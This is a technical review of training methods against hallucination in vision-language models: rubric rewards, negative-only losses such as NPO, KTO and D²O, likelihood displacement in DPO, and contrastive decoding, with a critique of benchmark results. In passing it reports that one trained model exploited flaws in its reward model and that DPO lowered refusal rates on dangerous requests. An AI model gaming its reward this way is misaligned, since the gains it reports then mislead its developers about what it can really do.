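In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the middle band by breaking each answer's score into separate checks. They had Gemini 3 Pro write roughly seven criteria for each of 50,248 questions about images, using the image and a reference answer. Some criteria test visual faithfulness, while others test the reasoning or whether the answer follows the instructions.

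During training, a large vision-language model marks each criterion as met ($s_j=1$) or not met ($s_j=0$). The reward for an answer is

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{ans}}+(1-\alpha)\sum_j\rho_j s_j,$$

where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ sets how much that counts, and the weights $\rho_j$ add up to 1. If each of the eight claims about the cat photograph were an equally weighted criterion, the description with the open laptop would get 0.875 for the second part.

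Some errors still cancel all credit, because the lists can include "pitfalls", which are likely hallucinations or reasoning traps that an answer must avoid. If "says the laptop is open" were a pitfall, the same description would get zero for both parts of the reward. The developer no longer has to choose cut-offs for the total but does have to decide which errors are serious enough to cancel all credit.

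In the full version of the method, each criterion also affects a particular part of the answer. Under GRPO, a criterion that every sampled answer meets has no effect on training. When only some answers meet it, the judge identifies the sentence that decided its verdict, and the reward or penalty applies only to the text up to the end of that sentence.

Tian and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B that averaged 64.93 on four measures of general and academic image understanding. Training with a reward only for the final answer raised the average to 66.25. Adding the criteria as a single partial-credit score gave 67.74, and applying them separately to parts of the answer gave 68.04. Most of the gain over the answer-only reward therefore came from adding the criteria, rather than from applying them separately.

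Scores didn't improve on every test. On MathVerse, a test of mathematical diagrams, the score fell from 52.16 with the simple reward to 49.37 with the criteria. Scores also fell slightly on MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, and on questions about scientific charts. None of the tests measured hallucination directly, so better scores don't show that the model's descriptions became more faithful.

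During training, the judge gets only the answer and the text of each criterion, not the image. If Gemini misread the image when it wrote the criteria, the judge scores every answer to that question against the same mistaken criteria. Partial credit keeps the information in middle-scoring answers, but neither it nor a pair of strict cut-offs can correct a confident error about what the image shows.

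## How can a model learn from negative examples alone?

Three procedures are called negative-only training. The first lowers the probability of each bad answer for as long as training runs. The second also lowers it, but either weakens the effect as the answer becomes unlikely or adds a term that keeps the model close to its starting point. The third, from Chen and colleagues, trains a worse version of the model to imitate the bad answers, then subtracts that version's word scores from the normal model's as the normal model picks each word.

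Both kinds of push repeat the same basic step, which is simple enough to work out by hand.

### What one push does to the next word

If $z_k$ is the score (logit) of word $k$, the word's probability is $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. To make a bad word $b$ less likely, training lowers $\log p_b$. The slope of $\log p_b$ is $1-p_b$ with respect to the bad word's own score and $-p_k$ with respect to any other word's score. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the scores by

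$$\Delta z_b=-\eta(1-p_b),\qquad \Delta z_k=+\eta\,p_k\quad(k\ne b).$$

The score of every other word rises in proportion to its current probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same pattern and describes it as the rich getting richer.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat, and after "The picture shows a" the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, "cat" 0.3 and "car" 0.1. A step of size 1 against "dog" lowers its score by 0.4 and raises the other two by 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its change gives 0.402, 0.405 and 0.111. Dividing these by their total, 0.918, gives new probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. "Cat" is now about as likely as "dog", although nobody labelled "cat" as correct.

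Now suppose the word at 0.3 is "fox", which is also wrong, and "cat" has only 0.1. The arithmetic is the same, so "fox" rises to 0.44 and "cat" to 0.12. "Fox" gains 87% of the 0.16 that "dog" loses, and more pushes make the result worse. The negative label shows only that "dog" is wrong, so the model's existing probabilities determine what replaces it.

| Pushes against "dog" | "dog" (wrong) | "fox" (wrong) | "cat" (right) |
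|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

The right word gains at first and then falls to half of its original probability. For a small step, the log-probability of any word other than the bad one changes by

$$\eta\Big(p_k+p_b-\sum_j p_j^2\Big),$$

so the word gains only if its own probability plus the bad word's is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities. At the start, "cat" and "dog" together have 0.70 and the sum of squares is 0.46. Before the third push they have 0.36 and the sum is 0.48, so "cat" starts to lose.

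The condition is hardest to meet when the bad word is already unlikely. If the model gives "fox" a probability of 80%, "cat" 19% and "dog" 1%, one update against "dog" lowers it to 0.2%, but also lowers "cat" to 11% and raises "fox" to 88%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single words to whole answers. The effect matters for VLFeedback because other models wrote its answers, so a negative may be text that the model being trained would almost never produce.

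### Why an unlimited push can destroy fluency

The simplest way to train on negatives is to reverse ordinary fine-tuning, a method called gradient ascent. It minimizes

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,v)\big]$$

over the negative answers. This loss has no lowest value, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The push doesn't weaken either. In the example, the first step lowered the score of "dog" by 0.4. Once "dog" has almost disappeared, each step lowers its score by nearly 1.

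The loss also covers every word of a bad answer, including the correct and purely grammatical ones. Lowering the probability of "The picture shows a dog" also makes "The picture shows a" less likely. Because all sentences share the same model parameters, the damage spreads to other text. This probably explains why EFUF produced broken sentences without its sentence loss.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied the problem in text models that had to unlearn part of their training data. Models trained with gradient ascent soon lost all general usefulness and wrote gibberish. Stopping early would help, but they found no pattern in the best time to stop.

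### Brakes that weaken the push

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), starts from the DPO loss and deletes the positive answer:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta h(y))\big].$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio from DPO. The gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta h(y))$, a weight that is 1 at the start of training and shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes less likely.

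KTO brakes in a similar way. Ethayarajh and colleagues' loss on a negative example is

$$L_{\text{KTO}}^{-}=\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(h(y)-z_0)\big),$$

where $z_0$ is the estimated baseline, which can't be negative. They estimate it by pairing questions with answers to other questions and averaging the log-ratios. If all the answers are negatives, training will tend to lower those log-ratios too, so the baseline will probably stay at zero.

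The table shows how strong each push is compared with its strength at the start, with $\beta=0.1$ and $z_0=0$.

| Log-ratio $h(y)$ | Answer is less likely by a factor of | Gradient ascent | NPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 22,000 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| −30 | 10 trillion | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| −50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

These factors are less extreme than they look. If every token of a 100-token answer becomes 10% less likely, the whole answer becomes about 38,000 times less likely.

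NPO and KTO differ when a negative becomes *more* likely during training. At a log-ratio of +30, NPO's gradient weight is almost twice its starting value, while KTO's has fallen to 0.18 times its starting value. KTO therefore does less damage when the judge has wrongly labelled a good answer as negative, but it also does less to suppress a real hallucination that is becoming more likely.

$\beta$ determines how early NPO's push weakens. As $\beta$ approaches 0, NPO turns into gradient ascent. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applied NPO to models that take images, with $\beta=0.9$. At that setting, the push falls to about 0.02% of its initial strength by the time the log-ratio reaches −10.

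NPO's shrinking weight greatly slows the drift but doesn't stop it. For very negative $h$, the weight is close to $2e^{\beta h}$. If each step lowers $h$ by an amount proportional to this weight, then $h$ falls like $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log t$ after $t$ steps, while under gradient ascent it falls in proportion to $t$. Going from 100 to 10,000 steps therefore only about doubles the drift under NPO but multiplies it by 100 under gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for how far the parameters move, though only for a simple two-class model whose training examples hardly overlap.

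The test of NPO used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama-2 model was trained on all of them and then had to forget some. It passed if its answers about the forgotten authors were statistically hard to distinguish from those of a model that had never learned about them. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, the only method that passed and kept the model useful was NPO with an added fine-tuning loss on the remaining authors. Versions of gradient ascent, DPO and KTO all failed.

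The most successful version doesn't learn from negative examples alone, because it includes the added loss. Raising the weight of that loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and usefulness, possibly because the loss preserved sentence structure while NPO removed the facts.

TOFU also has a different standard of success from image description. The ideal model on TOFU answers as if it had never heard of the author, so it guesses fluently and gets the details wrong. In an image description, those wrong details would be another hallucination. The results show that limiting how strongly training pushes down bad answers can keep a model fluent, but they give no evidence that the answers replacing them will be true.

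### Self-written answers as an anchor

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, tried to make text models less harmful using only human-labelled negatives. They argue that people identify bad answers more reliably than good ones, and they found toxic text among the positives in existing safety datasets. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D²O), replaces the human-approved positive with $K$ answers that the model writes itself:

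$$L_{\text{D²O}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}h(y_i)-\alpha\,h(y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

Here $y_l$ is the negative and $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are the self-written answers. The full method allows a different reference model for each term, but Duan and colleagues used the same one for both. With their settings, $K=11$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, this is the DPO loss with the positive's log-ratio replaced by an average over eleven answers. Making all text equally less likely would damage the model without improving the loss, because both terms would fall together. Averaging also limits the harm from any single bad answer.

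They trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better), and GPT-4 compared each trained model with the original.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins over original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on negatives | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1 |
| NPO-like loss on negatives | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3 |
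| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4 |
| DPO with self-written positives | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4 |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8 |

The NPO-like loss did about as well as DPO on human-labelled pairs, so the human positives added almost nothing in this dataset. Answers the model wrote itself made a much bigger difference.

However, Duan and colleagues gave the model instructions, including moral ones, when it wrote those answers. Without the instructions, harmfulness was 1.09, barely better than the original model and worse than with no self-written answers. People labelled only negatives, but the instructions provided much of the guidance that positive labels normally would. A developer working on hallucination would need an equivalent, such as prompting the model to describe only what it can clearly see, and that would help only if the prompt made the descriptions more accurate.

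D²O also reduced helpfulness, which Duan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. When they trained another model, Phi-3-mini, with added high-quality positives checked by GPT-4o, harmfulness hardly changed (−15.13 to −15.35), but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. In that experiment, negatives were enough to remove bad behavior, but adding positives improved the responses that replaced it.

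### DeepMind's decoupled method

At Google DeepMind, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, began with the model they wanted to end up with. It should write what the reference model writes, but with each answer's probability multiplied by the chance that the answer is good:

$$q(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(\text{good}\mid y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\big(1-p(\text{bad}\mid y)\big).$$

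The second form needs only negative labels. Training a model to match $q$ then splits into two parts. The "1" says to keep writing everything the reference model writes, which amounts to a KL term, and the rest says to make bad answers less likely. Training on negatives alone therefore maximizes

$$J_{\text{neg}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

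With both kinds of label, the objective gains a separate term for the positives:

$$J=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

In the example with two wrong words, the target $q$ removes "dog" and gives "fox" 0.75 and "cat" 0.25. This keeps the original 3 to 1 ratio of "fox" to "cat", whereas four plain pushes raised it to more than 17 to 1. The KL term prevents squeezing, but it can't move the right word, "cat", ahead of "fox".

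The KL term has to be strong enough. In this example, $\beta=1/0.6=1.67$ removes "dog" exactly. With $\beta=2$, the best model still gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, along with 0.6 for "fox" and 0.2 for "cat". Below 1.67 there is no best model, because making "dog" even less likely always improves the objective. In general, the $\beta$ needed to remove bad outputs exactly is 1 divided by the reference model's probability of writing something bad.

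Abdolmaleki and colleagues mostly used $\beta=2$ for negative-only training, which is the value this rule gives when half of the answers are bad. In most of their experiments, they labelled the worse two of every four samples as bad. Their negatives came from the reference model. A stored answer from another model may have a probability far below 1% under the reference model, and the rule would then give a $\beta$ above 100. Their derivation therefore offers less protection for a dataset like VLFeedback.

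Abdolmaleki and colleagues report the clearest numbers, from a robot that learned to stack objects from recorded attempts. They labelled actions from the first 40,000 of 140,000 episodes as good or bad, and trained the model to imitate all the episodes so that it stayed near the recorded behavior.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
| Positives only | 27 |
| Imitation plus positives | 26 |
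| Imitation plus negatives | 77 |
| Imitation plus both | 93 |

Training on negatives alone gave most of the benefit, but adding positives still helped. The labelled episodes contained few good examples, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that they built the dataset in a way that makes the effect strong. The robot could also learn good actions from the unlabelled episodes, so the negatives mainly had to cancel out the bad actions.

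They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on four of its own answers to each prompt, ranked by a reward model. It learned from negatives alone when $\beta$ was high enough, but it learned faster when positives were included too. The version trained on both was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, dropped partway through training. In simulated movement tasks, training on negatives without the KL term could quickly collapse, while training on positives worked with or without it.

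### When DPO lowers the positive answer too

Abdolmaleki and colleagues separated positives from negatives because much feedback doesn't come in pairs. Other developers did so because of likelihood displacement, a side effect of DPO in which the positive answer becomes less likely even though its lead over the negative grows. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the positive and negative answers became much less likely in both training and test data.

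If training could set each word's score independently, a small DPO step on a pair of one-word answers would raise the positive's score, lower the negative's and leave the rest alone, so the positive would always become more likely. Real models can't adjust scores independently because they compute them all from one shared list of numbers, the hidden state. Each word has its own vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the positive's vector minus the negative's.

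Suppose the positive is "No", with vector $(-2,1)$, the negative is "Never", with vector $(-3,0)$, and "Yes" has vector $(2,1)$. The positive's vector minus the negative's is $(1,1)$. A small move of $\delta(1,1)$ changes the score of "No" by $-\delta$, "Never" by $-3\delta$ and "Yes" by $+3\delta$. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the only score that rises is that of "Yes", the opposite answer.

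Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The effect can be harmless, as when Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", moved almost all the probability of "Yes" to variants such as lower-case "yes".

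DPO made two models less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even though refusing was the only goal of the training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the training pair were already refusals.

The theory from Razin and colleagues predicts more displacement when the two answers have similar hidden states. They measure similarity with

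$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the positive and negative answers. In experiments with subsets of 512 pairs, higher scores went with larger falls in the positive's probability. Pairs with low scores made the positive more likely. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the loss of refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a fine-tuning loss on the positives did.

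This creates a conflict for visual training, because almost-right negatives probably have hidden states very similar to those of the positives. Training on two descriptions that differ only in whether a laptop is open may therefore cause more displacement than training on two with little in common.

Chen and colleagues gave likelihood displacement as a reason for training on positives and negatives separately. In likelihood displacement, the positive answer becomes less likely even as the gap between it and the negative widens. A separate loss on positives depends on how likely each positive is, so it rises when that likelihood falls, whatever the gap. Training without positives is riskier. With the pair "The laptop is closed" and "The laptop is open", DPO's effects on the probability of "The laptop is" cancel exactly, because the words and their context are the same in both answers. Training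 on the negative alone makes those shared words less likely too.

### Later work on where the probability goes

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the side effects of DPO on Pythia-410M, a small text model. Their own method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the negative's log-ratio by

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the typical (geometric mean) probability of the negative's tokens. The factor is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1 and 0.01 when it is 0.01. The table gives average changes in log-probability, and in the middle row the model first learned to imitate both positives and negatives.

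| Training | Gap between positive and negative | Positive answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Imitation of both, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO produced the widest gap and did the most damage to unrelated answers. The words that were already most likely under the model became even more likely, which fits the squeezing effect.

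NPO and KTO measure only how far an answer's probability has fallen since training began. A negative that was almost impossible from the start therefore starts with a log-ratio of 0, and both methods push it down at full strength, even though the squeezing effect is worst for such answers. Gate-DPO still uses pairs, but the factor it uses to weaken the push depends on the answer's current probability, so it would be close to 0 from the start.

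*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the same problem in vision-language models to "easy negatives", answers that the model can already tell apart from the positives. DPO reduces the gradients from these answers, but often not by enough. Using only the lowest-graded answers in VLFeedback as negatives may select many easy ones.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* proposes training the model to imitate the negatives first, as in the middle row of the table. This makes the negatives likely enough that pushing them down afterwards causes less squeezing. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model beat one trained with ordinary fine-tuning and DPO in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. But both trained models still sometimes got stuck repeating themselves, for example by thanking the user over and over. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, imitating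 the negatives first didn't protect the positives. Using this method against hallucination would also require first training the model to hallucinate.

Probability taken from rejected answers can go to words that were previously unlikely. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained text models to rank answers by their average log-probability per token. After training, Llama-2-7B ranked the best answer first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but 89% of the probability taken from rejected answers had gone to one meaningless token, "textt", which had an extremely low probability in the original model. Almost every answer the trained model generated repeated that token.

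A shift in the hidden state that was nearly the same for good and bad answers caused the collapse. It lowered the scores of both by similar amounts, so the ranking loss hardly changed as the shift grew. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained 17 base models with the ranking loss, and 14 collapsed. Standard DPO produced a similar shift but no collapse, even with three times the usual amount of training. Adding a reference model to the ranking loss did not prevent the collapse, so they attribute the difference to how soon each loss stops rewarding a wider gap.

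## Does training on negatives alone match training on both for visual hallucination?

Training on negatives alone comes close to training on both in average test scores. Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on four preference datasets, and the versions that used only negatives averaged 0.01 to 0.51 points less than those that used both. But negative-only training left the model's score almost unchanged on MMHal-Bench, their most direct test of hallucination in longer answers. Their method, Decoupling Contrastive Decoding (DCD), never makes a bad answer less likely during training, so we can't infer from this result whether a penalty such as NPO would do as well.

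### A second projector that learns to hallucinate

DCD trains two copies of the projector, the part between the vision encoder and the language model. One, $g_\psi$, learns from the positive answers $y_w$, and the other, $g_\phi$, learns from the negative answers $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{pos}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,g_\psi(v))\big],\qquad L_{\text{neg}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,g_\phi(v))\big].$$

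Both are ordinary fine-tuning losses. Minimizing $L_{\text{neg}}$ makes the hallucinated answer *more* likely whenever the image passes through $g_\phi$. The two copies start from the projector of the finished LLaVA-1.5 model, and the vision encoder and language model stay frozen.

In the negative-only version, training changes only the negative projector's weights $\phi$. The normal projector keeps its original weights, so with the negative projector switched off, the model is the same LLaVA-1.5 that Chen and colleagues started with. Any improvement must come from how DCD uses the negative projector when the model answers.

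At that point the model computes two scores for every possible next word, $z_k^+$ with the normal projector and $z_k^-$ with the negative one. It then picks the word with the highest value of

$$z_k=(1+\alpha)\,z_k^+-\alpha\,z_k^-,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the subtraction. The table shows an example for a photograph of a cat, with $\alpha=1$.

| Word | Normal score | Negative score | Result |
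|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "dog" | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The normal model would have written "dog", and the subtraction changes this to "cat". This works because the negative version scores "dog" 2.0 higher than "cat", while the normal version scores it only 0.2 higher. If the negative scores had been 1.0 for "cat" and 1.1 for "dog", the results would have been 3.0 and 3.3, and the lead of "dog" would have grown. The subtraction therefore helps only if the negative version gives the wrong word a larger lead than the normal version does.

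A word with the same score in both versions keeps that score. This protects the ordinary words in a bad answer, such as "The picture shows a", which gradient ascent would make less likely. Wrong labels still do harm. If a judge had marked accurate descriptions of cats as negatives, the negative scores might be 3.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog". The results would be 1.0 for "cat" and 3.4 for "dog", so the subtraction would reinforce the hallucination.

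Subtraction can also promote nonsense words. A word with a normal score of −4 and a negative score of −12 would end up with a score of 4.0, ahead of "cat". The usual protection is a plausibility filter, which removes any word whose normal probability is less than a tenth of the most likely word's. It would remove this word, which has about 0.2% of the probability of "dog". Chen and colleagues' published algorithm has no such filter, but they say they used an earlier method's recommended settings, which include one.

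### Visual contrastive decoding, the baseline

That earlier method is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), from *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It uses the same formula, with $\alpha=1$, but needs no training. It gets the second set of scores by giving the same model a noisy copy of the image, on the theory that a model relies more on which objects usually appear together when the image is unclear.

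Chen and colleagues argue that noise imitates real hallucination poorly. In one of their examples, a noisy image didn't cause any hallucination, while on a different picture the negative projector made the model mention a motorcycle and people that weren't there.

Both teams tested their methods on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. The object is absent in half of the questions. In the "random" setting, the absent objects are chosen at random. In the "popular" setting they are common objects, and in the "adversarial" setting they are objects that often appear alongside those in the image. Each setting has 3,000 questions about photographs from MSCOCO.

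In the random setting, Leng and colleagues found that VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.29% to 87.73%. Chen and colleagues report the same 87.73% for VCD but 86.70% for the untrained model, which reduces VCD's gain from 4.4 points to 1.0. Their baseline is probably higher because they always took the highest-scoring word, while Leng and colleagues drew each word at random according to its probability. If so, the comparison between VCD and DCD mixes two ways of choosing words.

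The POPE figures from Chen and colleagues include exceptions to their claim that DCD beats VCD on every benchmark. In the random setting, negative-only DCD trained on VLFeedback scored 87.03%, below VCD. In the adversarial setting, it scored 83.43%, above VCD's 80.88%.

### Results on four datasets

Besides VLFeedback, Chen and colleagues trained on RLHF-V, BPO and RLAIF-V. In RLHF-V, people marked and corrected errors in the answers. BPO's negatives come from distorting the images a model receives, and RLAIF-V uses preferences from AI judges. The table gives the average score on six tests and, separately, the share of MMHal-Bench answers that contained a hallucination. The untrained model averaged 35.69 and hallucinated in 70% of its MMHal-Bench answers.

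| Dataset | Average, DPO | Average, negatives only | Average, both | MMHal rate, DPO | MMHal rate, negatives only | MMHal rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 35.87 | 36.59 | 36.84 | 65% | 70% | 69% |
| BPO | 36.21 | 37.34 | 37.35 | 64% | 66% | 60% |
| RLAIF-V | 35.62 | 36.68 | 36.73 | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| VLFeedback | 34.53 | 36.60 | 37.11 | 68% | 69% | 70% |

The average mostly measures general ability. It covers SEED-Bench and MMStar, two broad tests of image understanding, along with MathVista, MMMU, MM-Vet and HallusionBench. Only HallusionBench, which uses misleading images and questions, specifically tests hallucination. MMHal-Bench and POPE don't count toward the average.

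Adding positives helped most consistently on MMStar, where training on both scored 1.3 to 1.5 points higher than training on negatives alone for all four datasets. With MMStar excluded, negatives alone would have had a slightly higher average for three of the four. Because the MMStar gain was nearly the same for every dataset, it may come from a little extra fine-tuning of the normal projector rather than from the content of the positive answers.

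On MMHal-Bench, DPO had a lower hallucination rate than negative-only DCD after training on each of the four datasets. The average rate was 66% for DPO and 69% for DCD, compared with 70% for the untrained model. The test has only 96 questions, so each rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. On RLHF-V, the gap between DPO's 65% and DCD's 70% is about five answers. These results are too imprecise to establish that DPO is better, and they give almost no evidence that negative-only training reduces hallucination in longer answers.

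### VLFeedback, where cut-offs made the labels

The full results for VLFeedback show where its averages come from.

| Test | Untrained | DPO | Negatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 58.57 | 56.87 | 58.62 | 58.59 |
| MathVista | 27.9 | 26.9 | 27.5 | 28.1 |
| MMStar | 30.20 | 32.27 | 33.20 | 34.61 |
| MMMU | 34.6 | 33.0 | 34.4 | 34.1 |
| MM-Vet | 23.7 | 26.6 | 26.1 | 27.3 |
| HallusionBench | 39.22 | 31.55 | 39.75 | 39.96 |
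| MMHal-Bench score | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
| POPE accuracy, random | 86.70 | 74.03 | 87.03 | 87.27 |
| POPE accuracy, popular | 84.73 | 73.87 | 85.87 | 85.72 |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial | 83.53 | 73.57 | 83.43 | 83.53 |

Negative-only training raised the average score across six tests by 0.91 points over the untrained model. All of that increase came from MMStar and MM-Vet, since the gains and losses on the other four tests cancel out.

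Positives helped more here than on the other datasets, adding 0.51 points to the average. Besides the usual gain on MMStar, they added 1.2 points on MM-Vet and 0.6 on MathVista. One possible reason is that GPT-4V, a much stronger model than LLaVA-1.5, wrote many of the answers that scored 5. But MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so 1.2 points corresponds to fewer than three correct answers.

DPO's collapse on POPE looks like a sharp increase in hallucination, but it was the opposite. Half of the questions have "yes" as the correct answer, so accuracy $A$ and the F1 score $F$ are enough to recover the share of present objects that the model recognized, $r$, and the share of absent objects that it wrongly reported, $f$:

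$$r=\frac{F(1-A)}{1-F},\qquad f=r+1-2A.$$

In the random setting, DPO's accuracy of 74.03% and F1 of 64.93% give an $r$ of 48% and an $f$ of almost zero, compared with about 77% and 3% for the untrained model. After DPO training, the model answered "no" for more than half of the objects that were in the images, and almost never answered "yes" for one that wasn't. HallusionBench also uses yes-or-no questions, so the same tendency to answer "no" may explain DPO's low score there.

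This is a real failure, but it may be due more to the training settings than to DPO. Chen and colleagues used the settings from the BPO study for DPO on every dataset. DPO had its best average on the BPO dataset and its worst on VLFeedback.

The cut-offs may also have put DPO at a disadvantage, because the negative projector can learn from low-scoring answers that aren't paired with a positive one. Chen and colleagues don't report how many pairs or single answers they used, so the two methods may have trained on very different amounts of data. In the earlier Silkie experiments, Li and colleagues trained a different model with DPO on ranked pairs from VLFeedback, and its MMHal-Bench score improved.

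Chen and colleagues tried only one pair of cut-offs, so we don't know whether negatives scoring 2 would have trained a better negative projector than those scoring 1, or whether the middle scores would have helped. The projector learns to imitate every word of a negative answer, so it learns mostly true text from an answer with seven true claims and one false one, which is an argument for a low cut-off. But the lowest-scoring answers came largely from weak models, and the projector may learn their style along with their mistakes.

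### Training on positives alone

Chen and colleagues also trained a version on only the positives in BPO to separate the effects of positive and negative examples. They label the POPE results as adversarial, but the figures match those they report elsewhere for the popular setting.

| Training on BPO | SEED-Bench | MM-Vet | HallusionBench | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.57 | 23.7 | 39.22 | 84.73 |
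| Positives only | 58.64 | 24.3 | 39.43 | 85.73 |
| Negatives only | 58.60 | 29.4 | 40.17 | 86.25 |
| Both | 58.61 | 29.5 | 39.54 | 86.20 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of preference data comes from the negatives. They suggest that the model had already seen many good answers during supervised fine-tuning but no examples of hallucination.

However, the positive-only version has no trained negative projector, so it presumably answers without any subtraction. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the negative answers and how much from contrastive decoding. A fairer comparison would give the positive-only version something to subtract, such as the scores for a noisy image.

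Another experiment on BPO provides part of the missing comparison. Chen and colleagues kept the normal projector but replaced the negative projector's scores with scores for a noisy image or a different, randomly chosen image.

| What DCD subtracts | SEED-Bench | MM-Vet | HallusionBench | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for a noisy image | 56.98 | 24.4 | 39.01 | 85.67 |
| Scores for a random other image | 57.39 | 25.1 | 37.01 | 86.13 |
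| Scores from the negative projector | 58.60 | 29.4 | 40.17 | 86.25 |

On POPE, the trained projector scored 0.12 points higher than a random photograph, a difference of about four questions out of 3,000. Its lead was larger on the other three tests, especially MM-Vet.

The MM-Vet result is the paper's best evidence that learned negatives contain something useful, but it depends heavily on the dataset. Negative-only training raised the MM-Vet score by 5.7 points on BPO and by 1.4 to 2.4 points on the other three datasets. BPO's negatives come from a model describing distorted images, so they may resemble LLaVA's own mistakes more closely than VLFeedback's, which come from twelve different models. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the positive-only experiment on VLFeedback.

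The negative projector also benefited from earlier training on good answers. On BPO, it gave an MM-Vet score of 29.4 when it started from LLaVA's fully fine-tuned weights, compared with 26.4 from the weights before supervised fine-tuning and 26.1 from random weights.

### Are the differences larger than noise?

Chen and colleagues report one result for each setting, with no repeated training runs. Leng and colleagues ran their POPE tests five times, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MSCOCO images typically varied by 0.3 to 0.5 points between runs. Across all four datasets and three settings, the largest POPE difference between negative-only DCD and DCD with both was 0.24 points.

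The variation in Leng and colleagues' results is only a rough yardstick, because it comes partly from drawing words at random, which Chen and colleagues' algorithm doesn't do. A second training run could still produce a slightly different projector, and nobody has published how much that changes the scores. The two versions' similar POPE scores could mean that they are equally good or that neither has much effect.

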